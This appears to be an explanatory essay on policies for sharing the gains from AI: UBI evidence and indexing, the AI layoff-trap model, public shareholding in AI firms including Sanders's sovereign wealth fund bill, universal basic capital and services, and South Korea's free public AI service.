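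The people in these studies also didn't pay higher taxes to fund the programme, because donors, existing public budgets or oil revenue covered the cost. Under a national UBI, many people would pay more in extra tax than they received, and no experiment has measured how such people respond.

Finally, the studies took place in economies where people who wanted a job had a reasonable chance of finding one. Suppose 100 people are looking for work but only 80 jobs exist. If a UBI persuades ten of them to stop looking, employers can still fill all 80. The reduction in work that Vivalt and colleagues measured would therefore do much less economic harm if AI had made jobs scarce. But the experiments cannot show how people's health and sense of purpose change when an unconditional payment replaces work, since most recipients had a job or expected to find one.

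### The layoff trap

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that competing companies will replace more workers with AI than is good even for the companies themselves, and that neither a UBI nor a tax on profits would prevent this.

Suppose ten companies sell to the same customers, many of whom are also their employees. An employee costs $50,000 a year and AI can do her job for $20,000, so a company that replaces her saves $30,000. She then spends $40,000 a year less on the ten companies' products. The companies share that loss evenly, so her former employer loses only $4,000 in sales and comes out $26,000 ahead.

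The other nine companies make the same calculation. Once all ten have laid off one worker, each has saved $30,000 but lost $40,000 in sales, $4,000 for each layoff, so each is $10,000 worse off than before. A company that kept its worker would be even worse off, because it would lose $36,000 in sales from the other nine layoffs and save nothing.

Now suppose the government introduces a UBI, and the extra spending brings each company $15,000 in sales. Each company ends up $5,000 ahead instead of $10,000 behind, and the people who lost their jobs can buy groceries. But a company gets the $15,000 whether or not it lays anyone off. Replacing a worker still makes it $26,000 better off, so it still replaces workers.

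In the full model, each further job is harder to automate than the last. Each company automates a share (*s* − *l*/*N*)/*k* of its jobs, where *s* is the saving per automated job, *l* is the spending lost when a worker is replaced, *N* is the number of companies and *k* measures how quickly automation gets harder. The companies' joint profits would be highest if each automated a share (*s* − *l*)/*k*, so the excess is *l*(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*. The UBI doesn't change any of these shares, because it adds the same amount to a company's revenue however many jobs the company automates. With illustrative values in which AI costs 30% as much as a worker, a highly competitive industry automates twice as many jobs as would maximise its joint profit.

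A tax on profits does not help either. If the government takes 30% of profits, a layoff that earned the company $26,000 still earns it $18,200. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas instead propose a tax on each automated job, equal to the sales that other companies lose because of the layoff. In the example, the tax would be $36,000, enough to make the layoff unprofitable. They would combine the tax with a UBI or use the money for retraining.

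In the model, companies automate too much only if laid-off workers lose income that nothing fully replaces. If those workers quickly found equally good jobs, the excess automation would disappear, and if they found better ones, companies would automate too little. A benefit paid only to displaced workers also reduces the excess, because it replaces some of the spending lost when they are laid off. A UBI does not, because people receive it whether or not they lose their jobs. In this respect, the model supports the case for the targeted programmes that supporters of UBI want to go beyond.

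The model also requires several competitors, since a monopolist would bear the whole loss of sales itself, and company owners who spend a smaller share of their extra profit in the industry than workers would have spent of their wages. If owners spend more, or wages fall as people lose their jobs, the excess shrinks but generally does not disappear. If new companies can enter the market, a UBI could even increase the excess slightly, because higher sales attract more competitors and each then bears a smaller share of the lost sales it causes.

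Some of the model's omissions matter as much as its assumptions. It has no central bank, which would try to prop up spending by cutting interest rates, and no foreign customers whose spending responds to lower prices. It also includes income but not free time, so a worker who would gladly give up her job for a decent UBI appears only as a loss of income. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that their result is not a judgment on every kind of UBI, and that layoffs on the scale needed for it to apply have not happened yet. The model is a good reason not to rely on a UBI to preserve jobs, though most supporters want one for other reasons.

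### A payment that keeps up with the economy

A UBI that rises only with prices can become small compared with average income. Suppose it pays $12,000 a year, or 20% of an average income of $60,000. If incomes grow by 2% a year after inflation, the payment will be worth about 13% of the average after 20 years. If AI raises that growth to 10% a year, the payment will be worth about 3%.

That would not matter much for food, since $12,000 would buy as much bread as before. But recipients would have to compete for housing with people whose incomes had risen nearly sevenfold, and companies might price new medical treatments for those people too. A payment that covered every basic need at the start could later fail to cover rent, even if it was never cut.

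Growiec and colleagues therefore consider tying the payment to total output or to capital. The choice matters if AI shifts income from workers to owners. Suppose the average income is $60,000, of which 40% is capital income, and the government pays everyone $6,000. Average income then triples after inflation, and the capital share doubles to 80%. A payment that rose only with prices would still be worth $6,000, one tied to average income would be worth $18,000, and one tied to capital income would be worth $36,000. If AI stays a tool and the capital share is stable, the last two would be worth about the same.

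Indexing the payment to capital income would thus give people a rising share of the economy just when they lose their wages. In a model of partial automation by Growiec and colleagues, a capital tax that pays for a UBI indexed in this way spreads income much as giving everyone shares would, although a small group still owns the capital. But the payment would fall with profits in recessions, when people most need the money. The government could base the payment on a ten-year average of capital income and never let it fall below the cost of necessities, but it would then have to borrow or find other revenue in bad years.

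Sam Altman of OpenAI, who helped to fund the study in Illinois and Texas, has a related doubt. In April 2026 he told Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of *The Atlantic*, that he no longer believed in UBI as much as he once had. AI Digest's *Sam Altman No Longer Believes In Universal Basic Income* reports that he thinks a fixed cash payment may be useful but will not provide what society really needs as AI spreads. According to Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years*, he has not rejected basic income completely, but he wants people to have a common interest in the gains once AI upsets the balance between labour and capital. Weeks reports that he now prefers collective ownership, whether of compute, company shares or something else.

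A UBI indexed to AI profits would largely meet Altman's objection to a fixed payment, since everyone's income would rise with those profits. But it would not give people shares or a vote in how the companies are run, and the legislature could suspend the indexing formula in the next budget.

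## The case for public ownership of shares in AI companies

A tax on AI profits raises money only as long as the legislature keeps the tax in place. Supporters of public shareholding want the public to own part of the companies, so that it has a property right to a share of the profits. Private managers would still run the companies.

### From Meade's social dividend to Corneo's fund

The British economist James Meade worked on this idea for more than fifty years. In *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964), he imagined an economy in which highly automated industries need few workers. Wages fall, the owners of the machines become very rich, and many other people work for them as butlers and kitchen maids.

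In *Agathotopia* (1989), Meade describes a country whose government owns about half of the nation's capital, leaves the management to private firms and pays everyone an equal social dividend out of the returns. He called this "topsy-turvy nationalisation" because it reversed what Britain did with its coal mines and railways in the 1940s, when the state took over the management but had to use much of the income to compensate the former owners.

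The American economist John Roemer preferred to give the shares to individuals. Under the "coupon socialism" of *A Future for Socialism* (1994), every adult receives the same number of coupons, a currency that buys only company shares. People can swap one share for another and collect the dividends, but they cannot sell shares for money, and when they die their shares return to the state. Companies would still face a stock market, but the rich could not buy out the poor. Roemer also expected equal ownership to change politics. Someone who owns a thousand times the average shareholding may profit from a factory that pollutes, but an average shareholder probably loses more from the smoke than she gains in dividends.

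Giacomo Corneo, an economist in Berlin, proposed in 2018 that Germany set up a public fund to invest in shares and pay a social dividend. Growiec and colleagues treat his fund as a variant of universal basic income (UBI), and Roemer's coupons as a forerunner of universal basic capital (UBC). If Germany borrowed €100 billion at 2% interest for such a fund and earned 6% on the shares, it would make €4 billion a year, or a little under €50 per resident. If the stock market crashed, Germany would still owe the €100 billion.

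### Collecting a tax in shares

A government can avoid paying for shares by collecting them as a tax. Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, two American law professors, proposed this for AI companies in 2025. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, they call it a mistake to assume that people must pay taxes in cash when so much of technology billionaires' wealth is stock.

Suppose an AI company loses $5 billion a year because it is building data centres, but investors value it at $500 billion. A tax on its profits would raise nothing, while a tax that took 10% of its shares would raise $50 billion, at least on paper, without the company having to find any cash. The government wouldn't have to value the company to collect the tax, because it would take the same percentage of the shares whatever their price. *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* (Avi-Yonah, 2026) quotes Bearer-Friend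 and Polcz's remark that a company could no longer tell shareholders how much money it had made and then tell the tax authority "it made nothing".

Existing shareholders, including foreign ones, would bear most of the burden because each of their shares would represent a smaller part of the company. Bearer-Friend and Polcz also see the tax as compensation for the writing and other data that companies used to train their models. Harpaz (2025), in *Harpaz Reviews Bearer-Friend & Polcz’s Sharing the Algorithm*, reports that they consider a licensing scheme for that material too complex to enforce and only a partial remedy. A stake held for everyone avoids the need to trace the author of each work.

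As a precedent for taxes in kind, Bearer-Friend and Polcz cite a 1929 Supreme Court decision that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state put back on the seabed to help new oysters grow. Companies would no doubt dispute in court whether this precedent applies to shares.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz did not specify the size of the stake. Bearer-Friend says in GW Today's *How Could Tax Policy Mitigate Harms Caused by Artificial Intelligence?* that three Senate offices got in touch within a week after the draft appeared online, and that the 50% rate in the bill that followed was not in the original proposal.

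### The Sanders bill

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825) on 18 June 2026. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he compares the proposed fund to those that Norway and Alaska built from oil, and describes humanity's accumulated knowledge as a public resource "far more valuable than oil".

The tax would apply to any corporation or partnership with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI data centres, AI computing hardware, large AI models or advanced robots. A model would count as large if training it took at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold the Treasury would adjust as training becomes more efficient. The sales of affiliated companies would be counted together, so a group could not avoid the tax by splitting into small firms. Companies that lose money would also pay, because the test is based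 on sales rather than profit.

A company with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business. The public would then own half of Amazon's AI business, for example, but none of its grocery shops. The separated AI company could not have a parent company in another industry. It also could not share directors with companies in other industries, lend to them or form joint ventures with them. Ninety days is very little time for this. Google's search engine, for example, relies on the company's AI models, so it is not obvious whether it would count as part of the AI business.

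Sanders's bill requires the Treasury to hold half of a company's shares immediately after the company pays the tax, so American Action Forum is right that a company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 new ones. Press reports have described the tax ambiguously. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* puts it at 50% of a company's outstanding equity, which could also mean that the company issues only 50 new shares, giving the government 50 out of 150, or a third. In general, a government that wants a fraction *f* of a company must receive *f* / (1 − *f*) new shares for every existing one.

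Whenever the company issued more shares, it would have to issue an equal number to the fund. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) notes that this includes shares given to employees as pay. A start-up that attracts engineers with stock would therefore dilute its existing owners about twice as much as it does now.

The government's stake could rise above 50%, although American Action Forum describes it as permanently fixed there. Companies often buy back their own shares, and the bill does not require the fund to sell any when they do.

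| Event | Private owners' shares | Fund's shares | Fund's part of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tax | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| The company pays the tax | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| It issues 20 shares to staff and investors | 120 | 120 | 50% |
| It buys back 30 shares from private owners | 90 | 120 | 57% |

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would appoint the seven members from lists drawn up by Senate and House leaders, and the Senate would confirm them. At most four could belong to the same party. One seat would go to a representative of labour, and others to people with experience in public investment funds, AI, privacy and public safety. Members would serve for five years, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. They could not own shares in the companies, or work for one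 in the five years after leaving.

The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, but it would not have to seek a high return. Its representatives on company boards could pursue these goals even against the company's financial interests, which might make AI safer but would also tend to shrink the fund.

In his article, Sanders promised the government "equal representation" on each board. The bill appears to go further, because it requires the commission to elect as many directors as its shares allow. Many small shareholders never vote, so an owner with exactly half the shares would usually cast most of the votes. That owner could probably choose the whole board if the company elects directors by simple vote count. Sanders wants the government to have both income and control, unlike Meade, whose state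 gave up control in exchange for income.

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from the senator's office, estimates that a 5% annual payout could give everyone in the country more than $1,000 at first. The arithmetic is correct, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of the roughly 340 million people in the United States. It is less clear how far such a payment would go, and the bill also lists health care, education and housing as uses for the same money.

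The bill only authorises Congress to spend up to 5% of the fund's average market value, less administrative costs. Congress would have to pass a further law before anyone was paid, and could choose a smaller amount or none. The press release calls the payment a guarantee, but a basic needs guarantee has to be enforceable, and nobody could go to court to demand this payment.

The source of the cash is also unclear. Avi-Yonah points out that AI companies do not typically pay dividends. The commission could use its votes to make them start, but private shareholders own the other half and would receive the same dividend per share. To deliver $350 billion to the fund, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, more than the projected AI-related investment in the United States for all of 2026.

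The fund could sell shares instead, since the bill does not prohibit sales, only payouts that require them. If it sold 5% of its remaining shares every year, its stake in a company would fall from 50% to about 30% after ten years and 18% after twenty. Bearer-Friend and Polcz think the stake is large enough for the fund to sell shares regularly without losing influence, and suggest that the government could also borrow against the shares. Avi-Yonah worries that the revenue would eventually run out. If share prices rose by more than 5% a year, the fund's value would keep growing while its voting power shrank, so this objection applies more to control than to money.

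An American AI company might try to escape the tax by merging into a foreign one. The bill would still treat the merged company as American if the old shareholders owned more than half of it, or if the managers mostly worked in the United States and at least a quarter of the group's staff, payroll, assets or income was there. This rule would exempt companies with substantial business in their new home country. A company that underpaid the tax would owe a 60% stake, equal to 150 new shares for every 100 existing ones. Large buyers of AI would have to tell the tax authority who their suppliers are.

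The bill's rules on moving abroad are aimed at existing companies and would do little to stop an engineer from founding a new one in London or Singapore. Harpaz asks whether a country would damage its competitiveness by being the only one to adopt such a tax, and the rules do not resolve that question.

PolicySoup's *S. 4825 (119th) Legislative Design* lists the bill as referred to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described it as unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and Sanders would then have to reintroduce it.

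### Shares as a gift

OpenAI had already proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI, and Anthropic had suggested national funds with stakes in the industry. Sanders cites both proposals in his bill, although neither company had offered to give up half of its shares.

*The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake* (Chen, 2026) reported on 6 June that the White House was discussing a stake in OpenAI. In July, *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (The Irish Times, 2026) gave the size of the proposed stake and described the talks as early. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) reported that Sam Altman wanted the other leading AI companies to give 5% as well.

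If OpenAI is worth $1 trillion, a 5% stake would be worth $50 billion, or about $150 per American. A fund that paid out 5% of that each year would pay each person about $7. If every company covered by the Sanders bill gave 5% of its shares, the fund would be a tenth the size of the one Sanders proposes, and the yearly payment would be roughly $100.

Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* called the July conversations very preliminary and said a deal would probably need an act of Congress. The government took its 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel under an existing semiconductor law, which does not cover AI companies. Investors told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt or a way to win favour with the administration.

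Bearer-Friend and Polcz are harsher, calling the voluntary route a form of corruption in which companies pay the president to hold off regulation. They expect it to produce non-voting shares or revenue-sharing contracts, which this administration or the next could cancel without asking the public. They may be too quick to assume a bribe, but they make a good point about durability. A company that negotiates its own contribution can also negotiate the terms, and it has little reason to offer enough to pay for anyone's food and rent.

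### Accounts in citizens' own names

Under UBC, citizens own the assets themselves. The Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles, has promoted the idea for years, and California is studying it. Axios reports that Anthropic has argued for "universal pre-distributive capital accounts", with priority for people whose jobs are exposed to AI. "Pre-distributive" means that people would receive assets before the profits arrive, rather than a share of tax revenue afterwards. Growiec and colleagues describe a plan by Garman that would require large firms to transfer part of their stock to a public fund, which would issue an equal "supershare" to everyone.

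The only national scheme of this kind already in law is Trump Accounts, which Congress created in 2025. The government deposits $1,000 for each American child born from 2025 to 2028, and the money goes into funds that track the US stock market. Axios mentions these accounts as one way to distribute the shares that OpenAI and other companies might give. Under the current rules, the accounts would leave out most adults, including nearly everyone whose job AI is likely to affect in the next fifteen years.

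"Universal basic compute" would give people a right to computing power instead of shares. Altman suggested in 2024 that everyone might receive a slice of a future model's capacity, which they could use, sell or donate. If a law defined the slice as a fixed amount of compute, it would lose value as chips improved, just as a fixed cash payment shrinks relative to a growing economy, whereas a fixed fraction of all compute would grow with the total. If Growiec and colleagues are right that most income eventually goes to hardware, owning a fraction of all compute would be much like owning shares in data centres.

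### Whether ownership adds anything to a tax

Imagine ten people in a fully automated economy. One of them, Anna, owns all the capital, which is worth $1 million and earns $100,000 a year. The other nine earn nothing.

The government could tax capital income at 40% and divide the proceeds equally. It would collect $40,000 and pay everyone $4,000. Anna would end up with $64,000 and each of the others with $4,000.

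Or it could take 40% of the capital and divide it equally. Everyone would receive assets worth $40,000, which earn $4,000 a year. Anna would keep $600,000 of her own capital, which earns $60,000, and her equal share would bring her income to $64,000, the same as under the first option.

This fits the finding by Growiec and colleagues that a capital tax paid out equally spreads income much as UBC does. The arithmetic of the example works for any rate. If *t* is either the tax rate or the fraction of capital that the government spreads equally, each person's income from capital is:

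(1 − *t*) × what their own capital would have earned + *t* × the average capital income.

Under full automation there is no other income, so a tax at rate *t* shrinks the income gap between any two people by the fraction *t*. At *t* = 100% everyone has the same income. Growiec and colleagues note that this would match the writer Aaron Bastani's "fully automated luxury communism", except that a few people would still legally own everything.

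The formula takes the amount of capital and its rate of return as given, so the equivalence leaves out the effect of either policy on investment. An annual tax reduces the return on every new data centre, while a single transfer of existing shares does not, provided that investors believe it will never happen again. Growiec and colleagues cite this as an advantage of UBC, because it could avoid very high capital taxes. The Sanders bill would lose much of this advantage, since it also covers new companies and every later share issue.

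If ownership doesn't make the public richer, the case for it has to rest on something other than income.

Owning shares can give the public votes and board seats, which a taxpayer-funded UBI does not. But a government can get control without owning half of a company. Avi-Yonah recommends a "golden share", a single share that carries a veto over important decisions. Britain used golden shares when it privatised its utilities, and the US government has one in US Steel. A golden share plus a profits tax would provide both control and money, so public ownership needs a further argument, such as that it would last longer or be harder to avoid.

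**Companies that move abroad.** A company can reduce its tax bill by moving its headquarters or profits to a low-tax country, but a shareholder is entitled to dividends wherever the company goes. Growiec and colleagues expect more inequality under a tax because owners can move capital abroad, evade the tax or misreport what their assets are worth. Dishonest managers could still cheat a public fund, for instance by selling valuable patents cheaply to a firm in which the fund has no stake. But if the fund holds the same kind of shares as private investors, the managers would also be cheating those investors, who have lawyers to challenge them. Garman suggests basing each firm's contribution on its domestic sales, so that moving abroad would not reduce it.

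The government already shares in companies' losses through the tax system. A company that loses $10 billion this year can usually deduct the loss from its taxable profits in later years. The economist Dean Baker has argued that a 21% corporate tax therefore resembles a 21% stake, and that the government might as well take the shares. Avi-Yonah adds that a shareholder can wait for the price to recover before selling. A crash also cannot leave a fund in debt if it paid nothing for its shares. But if the price of AI shares halved because investors became less optimistic, families who relied on a payout set at 5% of the fund's value would soon receive half as much, while revenue from a tax on that year's profits might barely change.

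**Lobbying.** A tax takes $40,000 from Anna every year, so she has a reason to fight it every year. Once she has handed over the shares, her remaining $600,000 of capital earns the same whatever the other nine do with theirs. To get the shares back, she would have to persuade the government to take property away from citizens, which is harder than persuading it to trim a tax rate. Growiec and colleagues make a similar prediction but label it speculative. It seems plausible for accounts in people's own names, but it is much weaker for a fund like the one in the Sanders bill, whose payout depends on a vote in Congress each year.

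There is also an argument for distributing shares early. Growiec and colleagues cite work by Korinek and Lockwood that presents UBC as insurance against uncertainty about how AI will develop. If AI disappoints, the shares will be worth little but people will still have their wages, and if AI replaces most workers, the shares should be worth a great deal. Revenue from a tax on AI profits would in principle rise too, but a government that waited to impose one until most voters had lost their jobs would have to take the money from owners who had become far more powerful. If the shares had been distributed early, the public would already own them.

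### Why people must not be able to sell

In the example, each of the nine received assets worth $40,000. Suppose one has a debt to repay and another needs a new roof. Anna has $64,000 a year and nothing urgent to spend it on, so she offers to buy their assets. Both accept, and the other seven also sell to her over the next few years. Anna again collects the whole $100,000 a year, and the nine again have no income. People with little money have good reasons to prefer $40,000 now to $4,000 a year.

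Something similar happened in Russia after 1992. The government gave every citizen a voucher that could buy shares in the state companies it was privatising. Inflation was wiping out savings and many workers were going unpaid, so millions of Russians sold their vouchers for small sums. A few investors bought them in bulk.

Growiec and colleagues conclude that people must not be able to transfer or accumulate their holdings, or UBC would stop reducing inequality. Banning sales would not be enough, because a lender could offer $30,000 in exchange for the next twenty years of dividends, which has much the same effect as a sale. The law would also have to stop people from borrowing against their accounts or signing the income away. Inheritance would also make holdings unequal, though more slowly, because an only child would inherit both parents' shares while a child with five siblings would inherit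 the equivalent of a third of one parent's. Roemer's rule that shares return to the state at death prevents this and provides shares for the next generation.

Trump Accounts have weaker limits. Children generally cannot withdraw the money before the year they turn 18. After that, the accounts work much like ordinary retirement accounts, and owners can withdraw early if they pay tax and, in many cases, a penalty. The money can help a young adult pay for a house or a degree, but it would not secure an income for someone who never finds work.

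Under strict limits, a person who needs an operation cannot sell her share to pay for it. The limits also make UBC more like the alternatives. If she can never sell her share, borrow against it or leave it to her children, it is worth only the dividends it pays, and if a fund manager votes on her behalf, she may hardly notice the difference between owning it and receiving a UBI. She still has a legal claim in her own name, which a future government would have to take from her openly.

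## The case for state-run AI and free public services

People who receive cash or shares still have to buy food, housing and care at whatever price sellers can get. Supporters of state-run AI want public bodies to supply necessities directly and to own the AI that helps produce them. Most want to extend the model of free schools and public hospitals to more of what people need, while a few want to replace markets altogether.

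### Universal basic services and their cost

A group at University College London coined the term universal basic services (UBS) in 2017. Its report, *Social prosperity for the future* (Portes, Reed and Percy, 2017), proposed adding four free services to the health care, education and legal services that Britain already had.

| Service | What the state would provide | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shelter | 1.5 million new social homes, rent-free, with an allowance for utilities | £13.0 billion |
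| Food | A third of all meals for the 8% of households that struggle to afford food | £4.0 billion |
| Transport | Free local buses for everyone | £5.2 billion |
| Information | A basic mobile phone, home internet and a TV licence | £19.9 billion |

The total of about £42 billion was 2.3% of Britain's GDP. The proposal would pay for it by sharply lowering the income tax threshold, to £4,300 a year. Someone in the poorest tenth who used all four services would gain £126 a week. Dividing the same £42 billion equally among all residents in cash would give each about £12 a week.

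For comparison, The Independent reported the group as saying that a UBI paying every citizen the jobseeker's rate of £73.10 a week would cost almost £250 billion, or 13% of GDP.

This comparison favours UBS because only the buses and the information package would go to everybody. The new homes would go to those who needed them most, and the meals to one household in twelve. At the report's price of about £2.20 a meal, giving all 66 million residents three meals a day would cost about £160 billion a year. Much of the apparent saving therefore comes from targeting, which opponents of a universal payment also recommend. The bus estimate also looks low. Gough (2020), in *The Case for Universal Basic Services*, puts the cost of free travel at 0.26% of GDP, close to the earlier figure, but adds 0.63% for capital investment because free travel doesn't help people who have no bus route.

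Gough, who draws on a book by Anna Coote and Andrew Percy, has better arguments than cheapness. One is that needs cannot replace each other. More schooling does nothing for a hungry child, so a guarantee has to cover each need separately. Needs also have limits, whereas wants may not. A person can eat only so much, which puts a ceiling on the cost of feeding everyone. (This is less convincing for medicine, where each new treatment gives patients something else to need.)

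Free services also redistribute without a means test. Across 27 OECD countries in the late 2000s, public services were worth 76% of after-tax income for the poorest fifth of people and 14% for the richest fifth. A school place costs about the same to provide for any child, so it is worth far more relative to a small income.

The main objection is that officials decide what people need. A family with a phone contract and a car gains little from free data and buses, and it cannot swap them for a new boiler. Gough would have citizens' assemblies choose the services with expert advice. Portes and colleagues accept that people would still need some cash.

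Coote and Percy want governments to guarantee access to services, raise the money and set standards, but not to run everything. Charities, co-operatives and companies can deliver the services. Universal basic services (UBS) are therefore compatible with private AI, and state ownership of AI needs a separate argument.

### Luxury communism and the price of copying

Aaron Bastani, a British writer (not the economist whose model of European budgets appears above), argues in *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019) that technology is making one thing after another abundant, starting with information, then labour, energy, food and eventually minerals, which he expects people to mine from asteroids. When something costs almost nothing to copy, competition should drive its price to almost nothing too. Companies prevent this with patents, copyright and monopolies, so Bastani wants the public to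 control the technology. His programme for the near future is more moderate than the title suggests, and includes UBS, public investment in renewable energy and councils that buy from worker-owned firms.

The case for free public services rests partly on ordinary economics. Suppose an AI tutor costs $1 billion to develop and $1 a month per pupil to run. A company that charged $1 a month would never recover the $1 billion, so it charges $20. A family that could pay only $10 goes without, even though teaching their child would cost $1. A government could pay for the development out of taxes and give every child the tutor.

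The argument works well for software, drug formulas and designs, but it is much weaker for bread or housing, because each additional loaf or flat takes materials, energy and land. The government also wouldn't have to own the tutor, since it could buy a licence for all schools from the company. But a company with no rivals could charge a great deal for it.

### A public option

A government with its own model could more easily refuse a bad price. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026) propose an "AI Public Option", in which public institutions develop and run models under democratic control. Private companies could keep operating, but they would have to at least match the public model to win customers.

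They prefer this to Senator Sanders's plan for the public to own half of the AI companies. They argue that a government that owned a large part of Nvidia would profit when it sold more chips, and so would be tempted to weaken safety rules and suppress competition. They point to Norway, whose wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies. In their view, these stakes have not made the companies greener, and dependence on the companies has held Norway back from acting on climate change.

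Norway is an imperfect example, because its government earns so much from the country's own oil fields that it would depend on the industry even if the fund sold all its oil shares. Taxes create the same temptation. Sanders and Schneier would tax either data centres' energy use or tokens (the fragments of text that models process), and a government that relied on this revenue would gain from more data centres. But a tax at least gives officials no duty to maximise the value of a shareholding.

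Their model for the public option is Apertus, which Swiss public servants and university researchers built on an existing public supercomputer. They concede that it does not seriously compete with the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic on performance, but they rate it far higher on transparency, sustainability and respect for copyright. Apertus is good evidence that a public body can build a usable model, but weaker evidence that a public model would discipline private companies, because few customers will threaten to leave for a much less capable model.

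Sanders and Schneier also warn against confusing public AI with "sovereign AI", in which a government invests in its country's AI industry without necessarily controlling what it pays for.

### South Korea's "AI for All"

South Korea's plan, the largest current experiment, has elements of both state-run AI and free public services. It promises all of the country's roughly 52 million residents a free AI chatbot without usage limits and an agent (a system that carries out tasks) to help them use public services. As of July, the science ministry planned to release a trial version in late September and launch the full service by the end of the year (Koh, 2026, *Public service 'AI for Everyone' set for launch within this year*).

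The trial slipped to October. The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026) reported on 2 December that the operators were still doing final reviews. A launch on 15 December would meet the original year-end deadline.

Three groups of private companies will operate the service, according to *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public* (Nam, 2026).

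| Leader | Some of its partners | Main Korean models | How people can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | Shinhan Card, Tmap Mobility, Goodoc | A.X K2, Solar Open 2, Motif 3, K-EXAONE 2.0 | App, phone calls, text messages |
| KT | Daum, BC Card, Korea Educational Broadcasting System | Mi:dm K Pro 2.5, Solar Pro 4, Motif 3 | App, the Daum web portal, partners' sites |
| Kakao | LG companies, Shinhan Bank, Seoul National University Hospital | Kanana, EXAONE, K-EXAONE 2.0 | The KakaoTalk messenger |

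SK Telecom's version should let people obtain 83 kinds of official certificate and book hospital appointments, according to Ahn and Jung's Korean-language report on the start of the "AI for All" contest (2026). The company's phone and text service is for people who struggle with apps. All three groups plan agents that can answer questions and carry out tasks such as making bookings.

At least half of the AI use must run on qualifying Korean models and at least another 30% on models from other Korean companies, which leaves at most a fifth for foreign models. Han (2026), in *Can AI be a public utility?*, quotes the policy expert Pranab Baruah, who calls the scheme "essentially an industrial policy" because of these quotas. The quotas guarantee customers for Korean developers, but they could also leave residents with a worse service than an unrestricted operator would provide. Naver, which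 runs the country's largest mobile platform, stayed out of the scheme, reportedly because it would earn too little on its investment under the rules.

For 2026 the South Korean government is supplying 512 Nvidia B200 chips, 256 to the top-ranked group and 128 to each of the others. The Next Web's *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access* reports that the programme runs until 2030 and that the companies must match this support with their own money. From 2027 the state will also help with running costs. Han writes that it plans to cover them, but Nam reports that it will pay only part.

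The proposed 2027 budget contains 250 billion won for the scheme, about $170 million, or a little over $3 per resident. Seo's Korean-language report on the science ministry's 2027 budget (2026) quotes an official who expects the money to rent about 2,000 B200 GPUs, enough for ten million users a day.

The official's estimate of 5,000 users per chip is much more cautious than an earlier one. In July, Nam (2026), in *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions*, calculated that 256 chips could in theory serve 18.4 million daily users, or about 72,000 per chip. The calculation assumed a medium-sized model and four short questions per person per day. SK Telecom's A.X K2 is nearly ten times as large as that model, and agents generate far more text than a short answer requires. At 5,000 users per chip, the government's 512 chips would serve about 2.6 million people a day. Even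 if the companies doubled the number of chips, the service could become slow if a large part of the country used its "unlimited" access heavily. Kakao alone hopes for five million monthly users by December, as Nam (2026) reports in *Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts*.

South Korea's public AI service would benefit residents who now use free chatbots by removing usage limits, if its quality is good enough. ChatGPT had 23.45 million users there in April, but only 1.8 million people in the country paid for any AI service. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told the cabinet that the technology would be almost 90% as good as some foreign paid services, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026), though it is unclear how he measured that.

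The service doesn't provide food or housing, but its information and help with applications can still matter. An elderly tenant might learn from a phone call that she qualifies for a benefit and have the agent file the claim. Since means-tested benefits often miss people who are entitled to them, such an agent would strengthen the case for targeted welfare at least as much as the case for UBS. But the agent can only claim benefits that already exist. Haggard (2026), who is enthusiastic about the plan, makes a similar point in *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI*, arguing that a government can decide to provide access, but whether people gain depends on how AI affects their work and the decisions made about them.

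An assistant that handles people's taxes, medical appointments and benefits would also learn a great deal about them. President Lee Jae-myung defends the scheme as a way to keep national data out of foreign hands, and has suggested paying users a "data dividend" for records of how they use AI. Keeping the data in the country would not protect users from their own government or from the companies that run the service.

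South Korea has also tried something closer to state-run AI. In July the ministry set up a unit to build public AI services itself rather than hire contractors. It advertised 26 specialist jobs and selected 11 people, but four withdrew and it expects to end up with seven, according to Seo's Korean-language report (2026). For 23 of the posts, normal civil service pay is below 100 million won (about $67,000), while large companies pay some AI staff 200 million. The opposition wants to cancel the unit's 2027 budget, partly because its work overlaps with "AI for All".

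### California's insulin

California has tried to supply an essential drug, insulin, publicly. In 2023 Governor Gavin Newsom announced that the state would sell its own insulin at $30 a vial, with delivery in 2024. The state gave Civica, a nonprofit drug maker, a $50 million contract to develop insulin for the state's new label, CalRx. In January 2025, CalMatters (2025) reported that Civica had not started clinical trials or applied for federal approval. The state had set aside another $50 million for a factory in California, but later cut that funding to save money.

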